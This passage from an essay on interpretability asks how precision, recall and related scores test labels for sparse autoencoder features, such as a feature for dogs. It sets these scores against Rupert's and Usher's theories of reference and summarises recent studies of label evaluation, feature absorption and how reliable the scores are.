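Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ask which scores can detect labels that are obviously too narrow or too broad. They take a correct label and alter the list of inputs it applies to. The missing-labels test removes about half of these inputs at random, and the extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long. A good score should fall in both tests.

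They treat the label as the prediction and the neuron's activity as the truth, so their "recall" is our precision and their "precision" is our recall. The table uses our definitions and gives the percentage of neurons for which each score fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language models.

| Score | Half the instances removed | Instances doubled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 46% | 99.8% |
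| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on strong and random inputs | 88% | 60% |

Recall fails the first test because a random half of a label's instances activate the neuron about as often as the whole set does. Precision fails the second test for the same reason it favoured the class of all passages in the example of F.

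Balanced accuracy fails the second test mainly when the concept is rare, as is true of most concepts for sparse features. This affects detection scores, which are balanced accuracies whenever the sample has equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample but fails when half the inputs strongly activate the feature, so the weakness of simulation scoring seems to come from the sample rather than the formula.

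Only five of the 18 scores passed every version of the two tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity and two others closely related to precision and recall. A weighted version of pointwise mutual information, the quantity that Usher compares, passed with some settings and failed with others.

These tests change labels at random, which limits what they show about Rupert's theory. A random half of all dogs is not a natural kind, so he would never admit it as a candidate. But non-random classes can also cause problems, as in the poodle example. Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random additions with real broader categories and got essentially the same results.

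A further experiment gives more support to the forward direction. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label on several measures, and tested how well each measure ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, recall scored 0.80, precision 0.67, F1 0.81 and correlation 0.88.

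Someone who must rely on a single direction therefore seems to do better with recall. This gives Rupert and Usher some support, although the experiment pools all the pairings and so rewards a score both for choosing the right label for a neuron and for choosing the right neuron for a label. Usher separates these two choices.

### Measuring recall without a label

To measure recall directly, researchers have to find or write passages that fit the concept and check whether the feature is active on them. If it isn't, the feature may have low recall, or the label may be wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by not using labels. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active.

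The researchers tested features from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of their labels, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. So a label can describe a feature's activations very well even though the feature is inactive on most other passages of the same kind, but this was true of only a small minority of the features tested.

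Tian and colleagues tested whether the new passages were similar enough to the examples. They showed human judges 62 passages that had failed to activate the feature, mixed with activating passages and irrelevant ones, without telling them which were which. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the activating passages. This is good evidence that the failures were due to the features rather than to a lack of similarity.

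However, the features in the study were not typical, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped responding when the passages were shortened. Together these made up nearly 80% of their sample, and they note that leaving them out may favour simpler features. The score also measures recall only for passages that resemble 15 examples, ten of which are among the feature's strongest activations, so a feature could score 1.00 and still miss most instances of a broader label.

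### Splitting and absorption

Tian and colleagues found that wider autoencoders, which have more features, had lower average sensitivity. One possible reason is feature splitting, in which a wider autoencoder replaces a general feature with several specific ones. For example, it might replace a feature for dogs with separate features for poodles, terriers and guide dogs. Each of these may have high precision for the label "about dogs" but will have low recall.

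In absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to some of its cases. *A is for Absorption* (2024) illustrates this with one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Every occurrence of "short" should activate both. But training penalises an autoencoder for using many features at once, and the autoencoder can reduce this penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature. The "starts with S" feature then stays inactive on "short" but still activates on other words that start with S.

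The same thing could happen to F if the model's autoencoder also had the poodle feature. If that feature absorbed the direction for dogs, F could stop responding to the 49 poodle passages that used to activate it.

| Measure for F | Before absorption | After absorption |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active passages | 1,000 | 951 |
| Precision for "about dogs" | 0.90 | 0.895 |
| Recall for "about dogs" | 0.90 | 0.851 |
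| Recall for "about poodles" | 0.98 | 0 |
| Recall for "about dogs other than poodles" | 0.896 | 0.896 |

Precision hardly changes, so someone who reads only the activating passages would probably not notice the problem. Recall falls by almost 0.05, and would fall much further if a dozen breeds had features of their own. Harder inactive passages can reveal the problem, because the poodle feature is active on exactly the passages that F now misses.

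Absorption also changes which candidate the forward rules select. Passages about dogs other than poodles now have higher recall than passages about dogs, so if both classes are allowed as candidates, F no longer refers to dogs in general. Rupert would presumably say that "dog other than a poodle" is not a natural kind, but Usher would need some other reason to exclude it.

It would be odd for F's reference to change like this, because the language model hasn't changed. It still computes the same activations, and the direction for dogs is still present when it processes text about poodles. The only change is in how the autoencoder divides up those activations. Tian and colleagues point out that features are learned approximations of a model, whereas neurons are parts of it.

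By choosing how many features an autoencoder uses at once, a researcher also helps to determine the probabilities that Rupert and Usher would compare. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from known features, so they can check exactly when an autoencoder's feature should be active. They find a trade-off between precision and recall that depends on this number.

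### How far the scores can be trusted

Usher needs a "neutral context" for measuring his probabilities, and anyone who scores labels similarly has to choose a body of text. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They scored about 250 features at a time in two language models, varying the body of text, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer, and the wording of the label.

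For each variation, they calculated the share of variance in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share near 1 means features keep their relative scores when the set-up changes. These results are for detection, the steadiest of their four scores.

| What varied | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Body of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of activating passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
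| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label changed its score little, which suggests that the scorer responds to the label's meaning. Drawing different passages from the same body of text changed the scores so much that the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Some of the variation between bodies of text may be genuine, since a feature for legal terms should behave differently on computer code. But this explanation is less convincing for two general collections of web text, and van der Ben and colleagues found unstable scores between those too.

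In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's label test five times on one autoencoder and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. This small spread is compatible with noisy scores for individual features, because the errors largely cancel out in an average over many features. The average may be reliable enough to compare two autoencoders, but the score for a single feature like F could be mostly luck. Chanin adds that nobody can check the label test against artificial features with a known truth, because those features don't correspond to anything that words describe.

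Fuzzing, a version of detection, has another problem. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and says whether they fit the label. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, stores the results of many such tests. Its activating passages are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is usually exactly in the middle.

Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software because the database doesn't store them, and with randomly placed marks in the inactive passages, the rule's score fell to 0.880. The language models rarely repeated the rule's few mistakes, so they may have been using the labels, but their scores on this test can't establish that, because a scorer can do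 as well without reading the label.

Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best result that such a rule can achieve, and repeating the test with labels shuffled between features. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one commercial model had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which shows that the labels carry information about the features. This comparison doesn't help much to choose between close rivals, because a shuffled label for F might be "tax law", while the difficult question is whether F responds to the word "dog" or to the topic of dogs.

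### Which comparisons the theories need

Rupert's and Usher's theories both compare candidates, so a score for one label on one feature is not enough to decide whether the label is correct under either theory. The table shows which of the possible comparisons correspond to each theory.

| Comparison | Closest practice | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of several labels for one feature | Finding or writing passages that fit each label | Rupert's success rate and Usher's forward condition |
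| Precision of several features for one label | Looking for the single feature that best identifies a concept | Usher's backward condition |
| Precision of several labels for one feature | Rating how well each label fits the activating passages | Neither |
| Scores of several features, each with its own label | Ranking features or autoencoders | Neither |

For the first comparison, a researcher would write down rival labels for F, collect passages that fit each one, and see which set activates F most often. Rupert's version would leave out any passage that activated nothing that counts as a term. Sensitivity, as Tian and colleagues measure it, is a forward probability, but they measure it for only one label per feature, so it doesn't compare rival labels. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests that use newly written passages favour labels that are too specific.

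In the second comparison, researchers start from a concept and look for the feature that best indicates it. In sparse probing, they train a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from only a few features. With a single feature, this amounts to a search for the best representation of a given thing. In Chanin's tests on Gemma 2 2B, one version of this method had an average accuracy across 113 datasets of 0.763 with one feature and 0.800 with five. This small difference suggests that one feature often carries most of the usable information about a concept.

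But accuracy differs from precision. On a balanced dataset, a feature that responds to only a few instances of a concept has low accuracy even if it never responds to anything else. The poodle feature would therefore fail as a sign of dogs under sparse probing, even though it ranks above F on Usher's backward condition.

Researchers can also adjust a representation to fit a label. The Bau Lab course page *Automated Interpretability* describes how Bills and colleagues alternated between writing an explanation for a direction and changing the direction to match the explanation. In one layer, these directions had an average simulation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Changing the direction resembles Usher's backward comparison because both keep the label fixed and vary the representation, but it uses correlation instead of precision.

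People make the third comparison when they read a feature's activating passages and ask which label covers the most of them. Usher warns against this comparison because it favours common things. People avoid the worst results by rejecting labels that are obviously too vague, such as "text".

### What passages can separate

Aggregate scores may be too similar to show whether F responds to the word "dog" or to the topic, since recall is 0.95 for the word and 0.90 for the topic. Passages that have one without the other are more informative. The earlier totals are compatible with this breakdown:

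| Kind of passage | Passages | F active | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has the word and is about dogs | 900 | 870 | 0.97 |
| Has the word but is not about dogs | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Is about dogs but lacks the word | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 98,900 | 20 | 0.0002 |

F is active in most of the passages that contain the word without the topic, but in fewer than a third of those that have the topic without the word, so it follows the word much more closely. A researcher who wanted stronger evidence could write more passages of both kinds.

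*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* covers 3.5 million features in five models and finds that some, concentrated in the earliest layer, respond to a single vocabulary item and its variants. A label that names a word is probably right for these features. By contrast, Anthropic reports that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to discussions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages, which no single English phrase can explain.

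The same method can't distinguish the label "text about dogs" from the label "dogs". No passage contains an actual dog, so a scorer given the label "dogs" has to read it as "text about dogs", and will give the same answer for every passage under either label.

A researcher with records of where each passage came from could score actual dogs separately, like the recall of 0.70 in the running example. But she could not make F respond differently by changing the dog while keeping the text the same. Suppose a vet describes a real terrier and a novelist describes an imaginary one in the same words. The model receives the same tokens, so F is active in both cases or in neither. She can, however, vary the word and the topic independently.

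### Intervening on a feature

All these scores concern what activates a feature. Researchers can also change a feature's activation and observe the effect on the model. For example, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how Claude's replies began to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers turned up the corresponding feature.

Tests that change a feature's activation can distinguish features that respond to the same text. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might lead the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Two neurons with these roles could have identical precision and recall for every label, but changing their activations would have different effects.

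A label can also fit the activating text without describing how the feature affects the model's behaviour. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in two ways. They checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the text that referred to the concept. They also replaced the neuron's value with its value on a different input to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test and little or no success on the second.

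Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words related to reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. Their intervention score measures how much more probable a scorer rates a label after reading text generated with the feature altered than after reading text generated normally. They compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one could make almost any feature's effect easy to describe. Features that scored poorly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test.

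Neither Rupert nor Usher would count any of these effects when determining reference. Rupert requires a tokening to have some effect on a person's psychology, but the kind of effect doesn't change the success rate. Both theories would therefore assign the same extension to the two neurons that respond to full stops.

Adding effects to either theory would help with that case, but would not by itself determine whether F represents dogs or text about dogs. If turning up F makes the model describe a spaniel, the output is another passage about a dog, which both labels predict equally well.
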